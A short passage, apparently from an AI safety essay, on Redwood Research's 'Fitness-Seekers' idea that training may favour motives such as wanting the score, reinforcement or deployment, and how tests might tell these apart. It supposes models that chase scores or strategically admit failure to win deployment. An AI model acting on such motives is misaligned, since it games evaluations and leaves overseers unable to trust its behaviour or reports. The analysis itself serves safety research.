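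Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds other motives that training could favour for similar reasons, such as wanting training to reinforce one's actions or wanting developers to deploy the model. During ordinary training, a high score serves all of these motives. Documents like Højmark's might help distinguish them. A model that believed developers would discard the score before it could affect the weights would still try to score well if it wanted the score itself, but would have no reason to if it wanted reinforcement. A model that wanted deployment, and believed that developers deploy only models that admit failure, would admit failure even when its grader would mark it down.
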